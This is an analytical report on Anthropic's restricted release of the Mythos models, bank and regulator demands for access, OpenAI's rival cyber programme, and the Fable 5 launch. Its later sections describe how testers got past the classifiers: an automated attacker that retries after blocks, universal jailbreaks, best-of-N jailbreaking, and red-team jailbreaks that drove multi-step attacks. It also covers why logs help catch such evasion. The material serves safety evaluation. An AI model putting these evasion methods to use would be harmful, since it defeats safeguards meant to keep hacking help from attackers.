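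**Danger** is the explanation that best fits the June release, because Anthropic sold the model's general abilities to everyone and kept its hacking abilities for approved customers. Some outside commentators accepted this explanation from the start. In *Claude Mythos: The System Card*, Zvi Mowshowitz argued that OpenAI had acted on a general fear of the unknown with GPT-2, whereas Anthropic knew that Mythos Preview would give attackers ways into nearly all the software on Earth. The tests on well-defended systems don't support a claim that broad, but Anthropic did have measurements of a specific danger, which OpenAI had lacked in 2019.

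If the model was restricted because it was dangerous, the restriction could help only until attackers had an equivalent. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the AI Security Institute expected other developers to have comparable models soon.

The best evidence that Anthropic was short of computing capacity is a draft blog post about Mythos that the company accidentally exposed before the launch. The Information's *Anthropic’s Success Sparks Server Crunch* quotes the draft as describing a model that was very expensive to serve and had to become "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic had not intended anyone to read this yet, so it is unlikely to be an excuse. It shows that safety was not the only obstacle to a general release, though it does not prove that cost was the deciding one.

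Ben Thompson, a technology analyst, argued in Stratechery's *Mythos, Muse, and the Opportunity Cost of Compute* that limited computing capacity gave Anthropic a motive for restricting Mythos besides the danger it had cited. Anthropic was already struggling to serve its existing models, and users were complaining that their quality had dropped. Any chips used to run Mythos could not serve other customers. Subscribers would have been a particular problem, since they pay a fixed fee and cost more to serve the more they use. Thompson did not claim that the danger was invented, and he supported using the model to fix software before attackers could exploit it.

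OpenAI repeated the argument in a memo to its investors that week. Ghaffary reports in *OpenAI tells investors it has computing advantage over Anthropic* that OpenAI put its own 2025 capacity at 1.9 gigawatts and estimated Anthropic's at 1.4. The memo is weak evidence for the shortage explanation because OpenAI was competing with Anthropic for capital, and it cited Thompson on the reason for the Mythos restriction rather than offering independent evidence.

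Later events are consistent with a shortage. Before the June release, Anthropic made a deal to use all the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, according to Parekh's *AI: Anthropic's AI Compute Constraints throttling growth*. Fable 5 then cost $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens, according to *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. That is 60% less than Mythos Preview. The lower price could mean that Fable 5 was cheaper to run, although Anthropic may have accepted a smaller profit on each sale.

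However, a chip shortage cannot fully explain the arrangement. A company with too few chips can raise prices or limit each customer's usage. It does not need to vet customers, restrict them to security work, or keep hacking requests from reaching the model once it has more chips.

**Publicity.** OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called Anthropic's promotion of Mythos "fear-based marketing". Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of AI companies, made the same charge at greater length after Fable 5 came out. In *The revenge of Claude Mythos*, he called the pattern "scare, hype, release" and traced it back to GPT-2, whose announcement several of Anthropic's founders had helped write while at OpenAI. He added that Anthropic's valuation had jumped after the Mythos announcement.

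Only two months passed before the public release, which fits Marcus's account. But he described the pattern after he knew the outcome, and a company that was finishing its safeguards might have released the model on the same date. The scare also had a real basis, since Mozilla patched real bugs and a government institute confirmed that the model was better at hacking than its predecessors. Anthropic surely benefited from the attention, which is a reason to read its more dramatic statements carefully but poor evidence that attention was the purpose.

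Thompson argued that limiting access to Mythos would make it harder to copy through distillation, and so help Anthropic keep its prices high. In distillation, a developer trains a weaker model on a stronger model's answers, which is much cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic had accused three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. The website AIChief also lists protection from distillation among the commercial benefits of a selective release.

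Fable 5 has a safeguard against distillation, so Anthropic was clearly still worried about copying in June. This is only indirect evidence of its motive in April, though. Anthropic also gave Google access on the first day, which counts against this explanation because Google builds competing frontier models. Anthropic may have trusted Google to obey the terms and feared only copiers it could not sue effectively.

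AIChief suggests that selective release gives AI companies something exclusive to offer large business customers. Thompson noticed that the approved companies were able and willing to pay a lot. The launch partners include some of the richest companies in the world, which supports both points.

The terms support them less well. A company that could use Mythos Preview only for security could not use it to build better products or replace expensive staff, and those uses would account for most of an exclusive model's value. Anthropic also quadrupled the number of participating organisations within two months, and a week later sold a similar model to everyone. A business built on exclusivity would have widened access more slowly. Anthropic did keep one product exclusive, the version with fewer safeguards, but its customers are security teams rather than businesses in general.

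The model's danger explains better than the shortage of computing capacity why Anthropic chose its customers and limited what they could do. With unlimited capacity, Anthropic would still have had a model that could write exploits for amateurs and no classifiers it trusted to prevent this. If the model had been harmless but expensive to run, Anthropic would probably have sold it at a high price to any company that wanted it. The shortage mainly meant that Anthropic gave up less revenue by being cautious, although its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has said that withholding the model hurt the company commercially.

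By June, Thompson had tried Fable 5 and was giving more weight to the danger. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, published on Stratechery, he accepted that the cautious release had been justified.

### Unauthorised users on the first day

Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a handful of people in a private online forum had gained access to the model without authorisation on the day it was announced and had used it regularly since. Bloomberg relied on documents and an anonymous source. According to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026), the source also provided screenshots and a live demonstration.

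One member of the group worked for an Anthropic contractor and had login details. The group then guessed where the model was located, using information that hackers had stolen from Mercor, an AI training data supplier. The Decoder reports that the group's members used the model for harmless tasks such as building simple websites, and that they could apparently reach other unreleased Anthropic models.

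Anthropic confirmed that it was investigating. CBS News' *Anthropic investigating possible breach of its Mythos AI model* reports that the company had found no intrusion beyond an outside vendor's systems. The group could use the model but had not obtained its files, so Anthropic could still cut off the group's access. But the group still had access when Bloomberg published its story, two weeks after the announcement.

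Anthropic's monitoring may not have helped much, because it was designed to detect hacking, and somebody building a website would not look suspicious. There was also less to stop the group if it had turned to hacking. Anthropic was not blocking dangerous requests from its approved customers, so an intruder with the same kind of access would have had the same freedom. A public model with working classifiers has many more users, but each can do less with it.

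David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that a leak "was bound to happen". He reckoned that thousands of people at the approved companies had access. If each person independently had a one in a thousand chance of letting an outsider in, the chance of at least one leak would be about 5% with 50 people and about 86% with 2,000. The one in a thousand figure is invented, and good security would lower it, but a developer that keeps adding customers has to keep making each of them safer to hold the total risk steady.

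The reported breach, however, came through outside vendors that help Anthropic develop its models, not through Glasswing customers. Anthropic could have had the same leak if it had approved five companies instead of 50. A developer that wants to keep a model restricted has to control its suppliers as strictly as its customers, because even a model it never sells can leak through a supplier.

Lindner also concluded that if a random group on the chat service Discord could get access, China must have done so already. He offered no evidence, though a state agency can recruit or bribe a contractor. The restriction probably worked against ordinary criminals, who had no contractor to help them.

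The defenders had a small head start on the intruders, because many of Anthropic's partners had been using Mythos Preview for several weeks before the announcement. But on 7 April, software makers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the possible flaws that Anthropic had found, so the group would have had plenty of targets if it had wanted to attack someone.

Some defenders had no head start. Tech Brew (2026) pointed out that the forum group got access to Mythos before the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the US government body that helps protect the country's critical systems.

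## Banks left out of Mythos and OpenAI's competing offer

JPMorganChase was the only bank that Anthropic named as a user of Mythos Preview in April 2026. Within two weeks several other large US banks had access to it, and banks in Europe, Britain and Japan were trying to get it. In May OpenAI began offering a similarly capable model on easier terms. The excluded banks wanted access for themselves, and governments and central banks argued on their behalf, but none of them were asking Anthropic to release the model to the public.

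### What the banks asked for and received

Reuters' *Banking industry scrambles for Anthropic's Mythos as global regulators review risks* (20 April) cites anonymous sources who said that Bank of America had been in Project Glasswing from the start and that Citigroup was testing Mythos internally. The chief executives of Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley had told analysts the week before that their banks had access. S&P Global (2026) adds Bank of New York Mellon to the list. Senior bankers and regulators in Europe told Reuters that they knew of no European institution with the model. Some excluded banks asked whether JPMorganChase had received an advantage.

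On 16 April Pip White, Anthropic's head for the UK, Ireland and northern Europe, said that British banks would get Mythos "in the next week", according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Plans to Bring Mythos to UK Banks Within the Next Week* (2026). A few days later, people familiar with the plans told Reuters that banks elsewhere in Europe might get it within days or weeks, after security checks. Cyprus Mail carried the report.

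Neither group got the model on that schedule. Eurozone banks still had no access on 8 May, according to S&P Global's source. On 29 May Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said that British banks didn't have it either. He said Anthropic was willing to share the model, but the matter had been "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration" (Milliken, 2026, *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says*). Harriet Rees, a government-appointed adviser, told Seers that by mid-July very few banks in Britain had the model, and that these were mainly the local operations of US lenders (*UK banks' lack of Mythos access a wake-up call*).

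Japan's three largest banks asked the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, for access to Mythos during his visit to Japan on 12 May. Jiji Press' *Japan Megabanks Seek Access to Mythos AI Model* (2026) reports that the Japanese government had also asked, and that the US side promised to consider the banks' request favourably. The next day, a source said the banks would have the model by about the end of the month (Yamaguchi, Uranaka and Nussey, *Japan megabanks to gain access to Anthropic's Mythos in about two weeks*, 2026). It is unclear whether they received it. The banks would not comment, and Anthropic declined to name the 150 or so organisations it added on 2 June, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026).

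Not everyone who wanted access objected to the restriction. Christian Sewing, the chief executive of Deutsche Bank, said that "everyone is trying to gain access" but that it was right to limit access for now. The following day, Joachim Nagel, the president of Germany's central bank, called for wide access. Koranyi, in *German central bank chief calls for wide access to Anthropic's Mythos*, quotes him as saying that all relevant institutions should have such technology "to avoid competitive distortions". In the same speech, Nagel asked the authorities to prevent misuse of the model, which becomes harder as more institutions use it.

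The European Commission, the EU's executive, was also talking to Anthropic. Banking Exchange's *EU Presses Anthropic For Access To Mythos As Cyber Concerns Grow* reports that the Commission wanted European banks and companies to be able to test their defences with the model. It was also interested in access for its own experts. By the second week of May, it had met with the company four or five times without reaching an agreement. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic* reports that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier avoided the question when a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested access. Anthropic also declined an invitation to a European Parliament hearing on 6 May, citing short notice.

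In June Anthropic offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to Mythos. Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* reports that the EU first had to set up a secure way to use it. By 7 July ENISA had gained restricted access, which Euronews (2026) attributes to intense lobbying by Brussels. ENISA could now study the model and warn others about it, but a French or German bank still could not use it to scan its own code.

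### Protection and commercial advantage

Project Glasswing created some of the demand for Mythos. If a bank's competitors use the model to find and fix flaws in their software, the bank becomes an easier target by comparison, even though its own software is no worse.

How much an excluded bank loses depends on who wrote its software. When Microsoft or Cisco uses Mythos to repair a product, every bank that installs the update benefits. ING, the largest bank in the Netherlands, and the Swiss bank UBS partly relied on this, telling investors or journalists that they were working with suppliers inside Glasswing. But a supplier cannot repair a program that the bank wrote for itself decades ago. Alan Woodward, a cybersecurity expert at the University of Surrey, told FinTech Global's *OpenAI expands GPT-5.5 Cyber rollout to major UK banks* (2026) that some British banking systems still run on incredibly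 old code. He expected AI to be very useful there but warned that people would have to check its findings for false alarms.

Bank supervisors added to the pressure. According to a banking source quoted by Reuters, the European Central Bank and other regulators had contacted banks to ask whether they understood the threat and could respond to it. A bank can answer well without Mythos, but if thieves later break in through a flaw the model would have found, the bank will have to explain why it had not tried to get it. This gives banks a reason to ask for access even if they doubt the model would find much.

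A bank that wants the model for protection usually has little reason to keep it from competitors, though one that wants a commercial edge would prefer them to go without. Banks depend on one another's payments and loans, so a bank seeking protection may even benefit when its competitors get the model too. Bailey similarly said that no country could protect its own banks and consider the problem solved.

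The public requests were mostly defensive by this test, since Nagel and the others wanted more institutions to have the model. However, they were outside the programme and had no exclusive access to protect. The first US banks' views on admitting their competitors would be more revealing, but JPMorganChase declined to comment when Reuters asked about its supposed advantage. That advantage was probably modest, because Glasswing participants could use the model only for security work.

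The banks' eagerness is also a poor measure of the danger, because a bank can want a better tool without being in immediate danger. On 22 April a group convened by the Bank of England concluded that the financial industry was "prepared" for models like Mythos, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks ‘Prepared’ for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026). Hans de Vries, a former member of ENISA's management board, told the European Parliament that companies were already successfully repairing flaws with weaker models. Sewing said that Mythos had not caused alarm at Deutsche Bank. These people had reasons to sound calm, though, since depositors might panic otherwise.

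Payment Expert's *Anthropic briefs FSB as European banks remain locked out* reports that Anthropic also agreed to brief the Financial Stability Board, an international body, chaired by Bailey, that monitors the financial system. Banks without access to the model can learn from a briefing which kinds of flaw to look for, but they still have to find the flaws themselves.

### OpenAI's trusted access programme

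OpenAI began Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) explains that a request to find flaws in code could come from the programmer who wrote it or from an attacker. Refusing all such requests would obstruct legitimate work, so OpenAI decided to check who was asking. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated process, and researchers who needed a less restricted model could apply to an invitation-only tier. OpenAI also committed $10 million in usage credits to defensive work, a tenth of what Anthropic later offered Glasswing participants.

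On 14 April, a week after the Mythos announcement, OpenAI said it was expanding the programme to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. The model could examine a compiled program for flaws or malware without its source code. OpenAI at first limited access to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers (*Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense*, 2026).

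OpenAI had already rated GPT-5.4 as High for hacking capability under its Preparedness Framework. For GPT-5.4-Cyber, it replaced some of the public version's refusals with checks on the customer. OpenAI warned that it might limit access for customers who did not let it retain their requests, because it would be less able to notice misuse. This could matter to a bank that wanted to keep its code confidential.

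OpenAI released GPT-5.5 to the public in late April. On 7 May it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber in a limited preview to organisations responsible for protecting critical infrastructure. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates OpenAI's three levels of access with a publicly known flaw in React, a popular toolkit for building websites.

| Version | Intended users | Response to requests about the React flaw |
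|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | The general public | Refuses to write an exploit, but offers defensive help, such as a program that checks for vulnerable versions |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access for Cyber | Verified defenders | Writes an exploit and a vulnerable demonstration server to test it on, but refuses to attack a live system |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders doing authorised attack tests | Writes a program that attacks a named live system, and tests it |

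Users could not get even the most permissive version to steal passwords or write malware, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders* (2026). From 1 June, OpenAI also required individuals with access to its most permissive models to turn on extra protection against phishing, in which a thief tricks someone into revealing their login details. Organisations could instead confirm that their own login systems had such protection.

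Also in May, OpenAI launched Daybreak, which combined the three versions with its coding system, Codex, to help organisations find and repair flaws as they write software. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI's answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* reports that OpenAI had by then extended Trusted Access for Cyber to thousands of individuals and organisations. Its members included the large security companies Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, which were also launch partners in Project Glasswing. These companies could use both developers' models, so OpenAI's programme made more difference to organisations that Anthropic had left out.

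By early June OpenAI had given nine large British banks access to GPT-5.5-Cyber, including Lloyds, HSBC and Nationwide. FinTech Global reports that OpenAI had also given access to financial institutions in Canada and Japan. TechRepublic's *Locked Out of Claude Mythos, EU Turns to ChatGPT 5.5* lists the Spanish bank BBVA among the European companies that already had access to GPT-5.5.

The banks were getting a close substitute for Mythos in GPT-5.5, at least according to the UK's AI Security Institute. In its simulation of a 32-step attack on a company network, Mythos succeeded in three of ten attempts and GPT-5.5 in two. That difference is too small to show that either model is better. However, the simulation measured skill at attacking a network, and a bank may care more about how well a model reads forty-year-old code.

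### A short list or an identity check

Anthropic kept Mythos from the public, whereas OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to everyone and restricted only the versions that refused fewer requests. One of these, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was not supposed to be much more capable than ordinary GPT-5.5. A criminal could therefore buy access to much the same ability from OpenAI, but would have to get past the model's safeguards to use it.

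The companies disagreed mainly about whether such safeguards were good enough. In April OpenAI judged that its existing safeguards reduced risk enough to release its current models broadly, and it expected versions of them to be sufficient for the stronger models it was about to release. Anthropic had just reached the opposite conclusion about Mythos. If the safeguards were too weak, OpenAI was giving a dangerous tool to anyone who could trick a classifier, but if they were adequate, Anthropic was making banks wait for little benefit.

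Anthropic approved few organisations and monitored their requests without blocking them, while OpenAI approved many more users but still blocked some requests. A larger programme can be as safe as a smaller one if each account poses less risk. OpenAI's blocking and account security measures help reduce the risk from each account, but the company has published no figures showing whether they reduce it enough to offset the larger number of users.

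An identity check shows who a person is, which is useful if OpenAI later needs to ban or report them, but it does not show what they intend to do or whether they own the system they want to test. A dishonest employee of a real security company might pass, as might somebody using a colleague's account. The group that got into Mythos in April included a contractor's employee with genuine login details. OpenAI says that wider access also requires confidence about which systems a customer is targeting and whether the work is authorised.

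A short list makes these questions easier to answer, because the developer can inspect each organisation's security and talk to its staff. It also favours organisations the developer already knows. A small water utility may need help more than a large technology company does, but it is less likely to have a contact at Anthropic.

OpenAI does not rely on identity alone, either. Its April action plan, *Cybersecurity in the Intelligence Age* (2026), criticises limiting such models to "a very small number of approved partners", but gives priority to organisations that can protect thousands or millions of others, and to the financial sector before other industries. Because many small hospitals and utilities lack the staff to use the models directly, OpenAI planned to reach them through security companies and other intermediaries. OpenAI was also choosing customers for its most permissive model,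 but from a longer list.

Neither company has shown that its design protects more people. Anthropic reported that Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, while OpenAI reported in April that Codex Security, its code-scanning product, had helped repair more than 3,000. Repairing a flaw is worth more than only finding it, but Codex Security is separate from Trusted Access for Cyber, so OpenAI's figure is little evidence of the effect of checking identities.

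### Did OpenAI's offer change Anthropic's plans?

OpenAI's programme came before Mythos, so it could not have been created in response. But OpenAI may well have changed how it promoted the programme once it found customers who badly wanted a product that Anthropic would not sell them. In its April action plan, OpenAI argued against an approach that closely resembled Project Glasswing. In May George Osborne, a former British finance minister who now works for OpenAI, wrote to the European Commission to offer access while Anthropic's talks with Brussels were progressing slowly. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* describes competitors as positioning themselves as alternatives for regulators who could not get Mythos.

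The evidence that OpenAI's offer influenced Anthropic is weaker. White promised British banks access on 16 April, two days after OpenAI announced GPT-5.4-Cyber and three weeks before it offered GPT-5.5-Cyber. Two days is very little time to plan an expansion that requires security checks, so Anthropic had probably already intended to admit more organisations.

The expansion on 2 June also looks like the continuation of a plan. The new organisations were based in more than 15 countries, and Anthropic said that most of them provided critical infrastructure to many others, in fields such as power, healthcare and communications. Anthropic may have moved faster because of OpenAI, but Reuters' *Anthropic Mythos access to quadruple to about 200 Glasswing partners* (2026) reports that each organisation still had to meet the company's security requirements before it could use the model.

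The delay in giving British banks access doesn't clearly show whether Anthropic was worried about losing them. After nine of them had a competing model, Anthropic said that a more cautious rollout remained appropriate, and in July the head of one of Britain's largest banks said that the big lenders still had no date for access. A company worried about losing these customers would be expected to move faster, but Bailey had blamed the delay on the US administration, so Anthropic may have wanted to give the banks access sooner and been unable to.

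OpenAI's influence on Anthropic is most plausible in the case of ENISA. On 11 May the Commission publicly contrasted OpenAI, which had volunteered access, with Anthropic, which had not. Regnier said a similar result with Anthropic would be ideal. About three weeks later, Anthropic offered ENISA its model. A company that wants to sell in Europe has good reason to avoid looking less cooperative than its main rival. However, Brussels had also been lobbying Anthropic directly and would gain new legal powers over AI developers in August, and any of these pressures could have been enough to prompt the offer.

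On this evidence, both companies mainly followed plans they had already made, and OpenAI adjusted its sales pitch to take advantage of Anthropic's restriction. OpenAI's offer both eased and added to the pressure on Anthropic. A bank with GPT-5.5-Cyber needed Mythos less for its own protection, so it had less reason to keep asking for access. But Anthropic now risked losing that bank as a customer, and withholding Mythos did less to keep similar abilities away from attackers. In early June, Anthropic responded by approving more customers, which could meet the banks' requests without weakening any safeguard for the public.

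### Who should choose?

Anthropic had some claim to choose the first users of Mythos. It had built the model, knew more about its abilities than anyone else, and would get much of the blame for an attack. No public body had a selection procedure ready in April, and designing one would have taken time that defenders needed.

Most of Anthropic's launch partners fit the sensible rule of starting with organisations whose repairs protect the most people. When Apple or the Linux Foundation repairs a flaw, everyone who installs the update benefits. The rule explains the choice of banks less well. When JPMorganChase repairs its own software, it mainly protects itself and its customers, and a large German or Japanese bank could do the same. Anthropic might have preferred US banks because it already worked with them or could check their security more quickly, but these practical reasons do not show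 that the excluded banks had a weaker claim to protection.

Nagel's proposal to give all relevant institutions access addresses this unfairness directly, but it doesn't define which institutions are relevant. A bank that processes payments for half a country has a strong claim, and perhaps so does the small company that wrote its payment software. Giving access to all of them would also make the model harder to secure.

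OpenAI prefers to use objective criteria and automate decisions about access as far as possible. It wrote in April that it did not think it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". An applicant can find out what an identity check requires, which is fairer than waiting for an invitation. But OpenAI writes the criteria, decides which industries come first and can change both. Osborne argued, according to Quartz (2026), that AI developers alone should not determine what is safe. The same argument applies to deciding who is a legitimate defender.

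The European Commission has proposed criteria from outside the industry. In the European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, it accepted that safety may justify restricting a model, but complained that developers often do not explain how they select customers. It promised a "European Blueprint" by the end of the year, with

- criteria for different kinds of applicant, such as public authorities, infrastructure operators, security companies and researchers
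- security conditions that applicants must meet, and a simpler process for giving access to those who qualify
- early notice from developers about planned trusted access programmes
- plans for what the EU will do if a developer or a foreign government withdraws access.

OpenAI's *Advancing responsible AI across Europe* (2026) says that the company's approach aligns with the Blueprint. OpenAI can easily take this position because the Blueprint will create no new obligations for developers.

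Since 2 August the European Commission has been able to demand access to the most advanced models to evaluate them, and it can require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model that breaks the rules on serious risks. These powers are binding, but neither gives a bank the right to buy access. A regulator could therefore examine a model while the banks it was worried about still could not use it.

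In Britain, Rohit Dhawan, the head of AI at Lloyds Banking Group and another government adviser, suggested bringing AI companies under financial regulation by designating them as "critical" providers to banks. Regulators would then know more about the companies banks depend on, although the designation would not by itself decide who gets a new model first. Rees wanted Britain to develop its own AI models and build relationships with companies in other countries, including France and China. That would take years, but a bank with several possible suppliers would be less affected if one of them denied it access to a model.

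Published criteria would be more useful if an excluded organisation could ask somebody outside the company to review its case. The developer might still refuse applicants with poor security to protect the model, but it would have to give that reason and let them fix the problem. This procedure would have to exist before the next model arrives. Even if the Commission publishes its Blueprint on time, it will come at least six months after US banks began using Mythos Preview.

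## Fable 5: turning the restricted model into a product

Nine weeks after saying it would not sell Mythos Preview to the public, Anthropic put Fable 5, a model of the same class, on general sale. It used classifiers to keep ordinary customers from using the model's most dangerous abilities. Anthropic also required businesses to let it keep records of their use for 30 days so it could spot attacks the classifiers had missed. Some of its largest customers refused, and by September Anthropic had rewritten the rule for them.

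### From 28 May to 9 June

On 28 May Anthropic launched Opus 4.8, then the best model it sold to the public, and promised a better one. It wrote that models as capable as Mythos Preview needed stronger safeguards against hacking before a general release. It said it was making "swift progress" on these and expected to offer such models to all customers "in the coming weeks".

On 1 June Anthropic confidentially submitted a draft S-1 to the US securities regulator, which reviews such drafts before the public sees them. The company had not yet decided how many shares to sell or at what price.

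On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 new organisations to Project Glasswing. It estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. It also expected many other AI companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months, and warned that they might release them without safeguards. In the same post, it wrote that a general release would require safeguards that it had not yet built and that, as far as it knew, no other developer had either.

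One week later, Anthropic called its safeguards "robust enough for a general release". It began selling Fable 5 to everyone on 9 June and offered Mythos 5 to the organisations that already had Mythos Preview. Three days later a US government order took both models offline, and customers did not get Fable 5 back until 1 July.

### One model with two sets of safeguards

Fable 5 and Mythos 5 differ only in their safeguards. In Fable 5, a detector called a probe monitors the model's internal activity. If the probe finds something suspicious, it passes the conversation to a separate AI model, which helps decide whether to block it. After a block, users of Anthropic's apps see a notice and get an answer from Opus 4.8 instead. A program using the API gets a refusal and a reason, unless its developer has turned on the automatic switch to Opus. According to Anthropic, more than 95% of early sessions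 involved no switch.

The classifiers cover four subjects:

- hacking, including work that could help either an attacker or a defender
- most of biology and chemistry
- distillation
- the development of frontier models, such as designing the chips or software used to train them.

Anthropic initially designed Fable 5 to give less effective help with work on frontier models, and disclosed in the system card that users would not be able to see when this happened. Two days after the launch, it replaced the hidden safeguard with a visible switch to Opus. Anthropic said it restricted this help to avoid speeding up developers with weaker safeguards, but the restriction also hinders its competitors.

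Approved customers get only the abilities they need. Glasswing partners can use Mythos 5 for hacking work. Anthropic planned to give selected biology researchers a version that answers their questions but still blocks hacking. Anthropic charges the same price for Fable 5 and Mythos 5. If it had restricted Mythos mainly to sell exclusivity, it would probably have charged more for it.

### What Anthropic's tests found

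With its safeguards off, the new model was a better hacker than the one Anthropic had withheld in April.

| Test without safeguards | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | Mythos 5 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Writing working exploits for known Firefox flaws | 8.8% | 70.8% | 88.4% |
| Completing the stages of an exploit against V8, which runs websites' code in the Chrome browser | 40% | 69% | 78% |
| Reproducing known flaws in open-source software | 78.1% | 83.1% | 83.8% |

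The safety of the general release therefore depended on the classifiers. They almost always worked when nobody tried to evade them. In the V8 test, they flagged 407 of 410 attempts, though only after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic concluded that Fable 5 was no more useful for hacking than Opus 4.8.

Real attackers will look for a jailbreak, a trick that gets a model past its safeguards. Anthropic worried most about universal jailbreaks, which unlock most or all hacking tasks at once. It built an automated attacker that could back up and try again whenever it was blocked. This attacker got Fable 5 to complete 5% of a set of short hacking tasks, compared with 57% for Opus 4.8 and 73% for Opus 4.7. Anthropic did not consider the 5% a serious weakness, because some of the tasks were simple and had legitimate uses.

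Outside testers had mixed results. Anthropic's launch announcement cited a bug bounty, a contest that pays people for finding flaws, in which more than 1,000 hours of attacks had produced no universal jailbreak. This is less direct evidence about Fable 5 than it sounds because, according to the system card, most of those contestants were attacking Opus 4.8 behind similar classifiers. A private contest tested Fable 5 itself but received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Contestants also could not automate their attacks through the API or rewind a conversation after a block, as a real attacker might.

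The UK's AI Security Institute made more progress, finding a jailbreak within a few hours that made Fable 5 answer single questions about hacking. After about two more days, its testers could sometimes get the model to carry out several steps of an attack. They could not yet make it complete a long attack reliably, but they were still trying when Anthropic released it. Another tester, Trajectory Labs, used a jailbreak to exploit a Firefox flaw with Opus 4.8 running behind Fable's safeguards. It needed five days to adapt the method to the launch version of the safeguards.

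Anthropic expected the classifiers to withstand several days of continuous attack by top experts, but it did not claim they were unbreakable. It planned to detect and fix any jailbreak before attackers could use it at scale, and it wanted to keep customers' logs so that it could notice attacks in time.

### Why 9 June?

Dianne Na Penn, a head of product management at Anthropic, said the timing of the release was "very much due to us feeling more confident with our safety guardrails" (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*). The test results support her explanation. In April Anthropic had no classifiers it trusted to contain such a model, and by June its automated attacker failed at 95% of the tasks.

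Better safeguards explain why Anthropic could release the model in June, but they do not fully explain the date. Before it had all the test results, the company told customers to expect the model within weeks, and it launched before the British testers had finished. On 2 June it said that the necessary safeguards did not yet exist, which is hard to reconcile with a launch seven days later. The classifiers almost certainly existed by 2 June, since contestants had made about 100,000 attempts to beat them by 5 June. Anthropic may have meant that it had not finished testing them.

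The forecast about rivals explains the expansion of Glasswing better than the release of Fable 5. If attackers would have similar models in 6 to 12 months, defenders needed to start repairing their software immediately. But Fable 5 gave defenders no more help with hacking than Opus 4.8 did, so selling it to everyone did little to prepare them. Anthropic could also have tested it for another month and still released it well within the 6 to 12 months. The forecast did give Anthropic a commercial reason to hurry, because it had only a limited time to sell something its rivals could not match.

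Nolan noted that the launch came just over a week after the confidential filing, but this is weak evidence that Anthropic chose that week to please investors. Nobody could buy shares on 9 June, and a successful launch in July would also have given Anthropic something to show investors before the public offering. Anthropic had promised the release before it filed, but the order of the two announcements proves little because companies prepare such filings well in advance.

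The clearest sign of commercial hurry is the design of Anthropic's safeguards. Anthropic wrote that its priority was to release Fable 5 safely as soon as it could, "even at the cost of overly broad safeguards". It blocked most of biology and promised to narrow the restrictions later. With less hurry, it could have spent the summer training its classifiers to distinguish dangerous biology from ordinary biology. The broad restrictions made the model less useful to biologists but did not obviously make it more dangerous to the public. However, launching before the British tests were complete did transfer some risk to the public.

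Anthropic was also still short of computing capacity when it launched Fable 5, so it initially planned to include the model in subscriptions only until 22 June. After that, subscribers would have to pay for their usage until Anthropic had enough capacity to restore the model to their plans.

New safeguards best explain why Anthropic released the model in June rather than April, and why it withheld the hacking abilities. A desire to sell the model quickly best explains why it did not wait for narrower classifiers or the end of the British tests. The public record does not show how much each contributed. Anthropic had said it would release such a model once its safeguards were "strong enough to reliably prevent misuse", but that condition included no numerical threshold. Outsiders cannot tell whether the classifiers met a standard set in advance or whether Anthropic adjusted the standard to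 fit the results. They also do not know when it chose the launch date, or whether it would have postponed the launch if the institute had found a universal jailbreak.

### Thirty days of logs

Many businesses used Anthropic's earlier models under zero data retention, an arrangement in which the developer does not keep prompts or answers after processing them. For Fable 5, Anthropic required 30 days of retention, even for customers who bought access through a cloud company. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that the rule overrode zero-retention agreements customers had already negotiated and allowed no opt-out.

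Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* (2026) uses best-of-N jailbreaking to illustrate the need for logs. An attacker sends hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping that one gets through. If each version has a 0.5% chance of success, an attacker who sends 500 has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once. The classifier mistook the successful version for a harmless request, so checking that version again by itself may not reveal the attack. The hundreds of near-copies would reveal it, but only if they had been logged.

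Logs can also reveal an extortion campaign spread over many sessions, or a thief using an employee's stolen login. Anthropic hoped to use them to correct false alarms too, so it could block fewer harmless requests.

Anthropic promised not to train models on the data, and by default no employee could read a customer's conversations. A small group of reviewers could examine material that automated systems had flagged, and each review left a record that they could not alter. Anthropic would delete most data after 30 days but could keep some flagged material for up to two years, according to Warren's *Microsoft restricts Claude Fable for employees over data retention concerns* (2026).

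### Why companies with secrets objected

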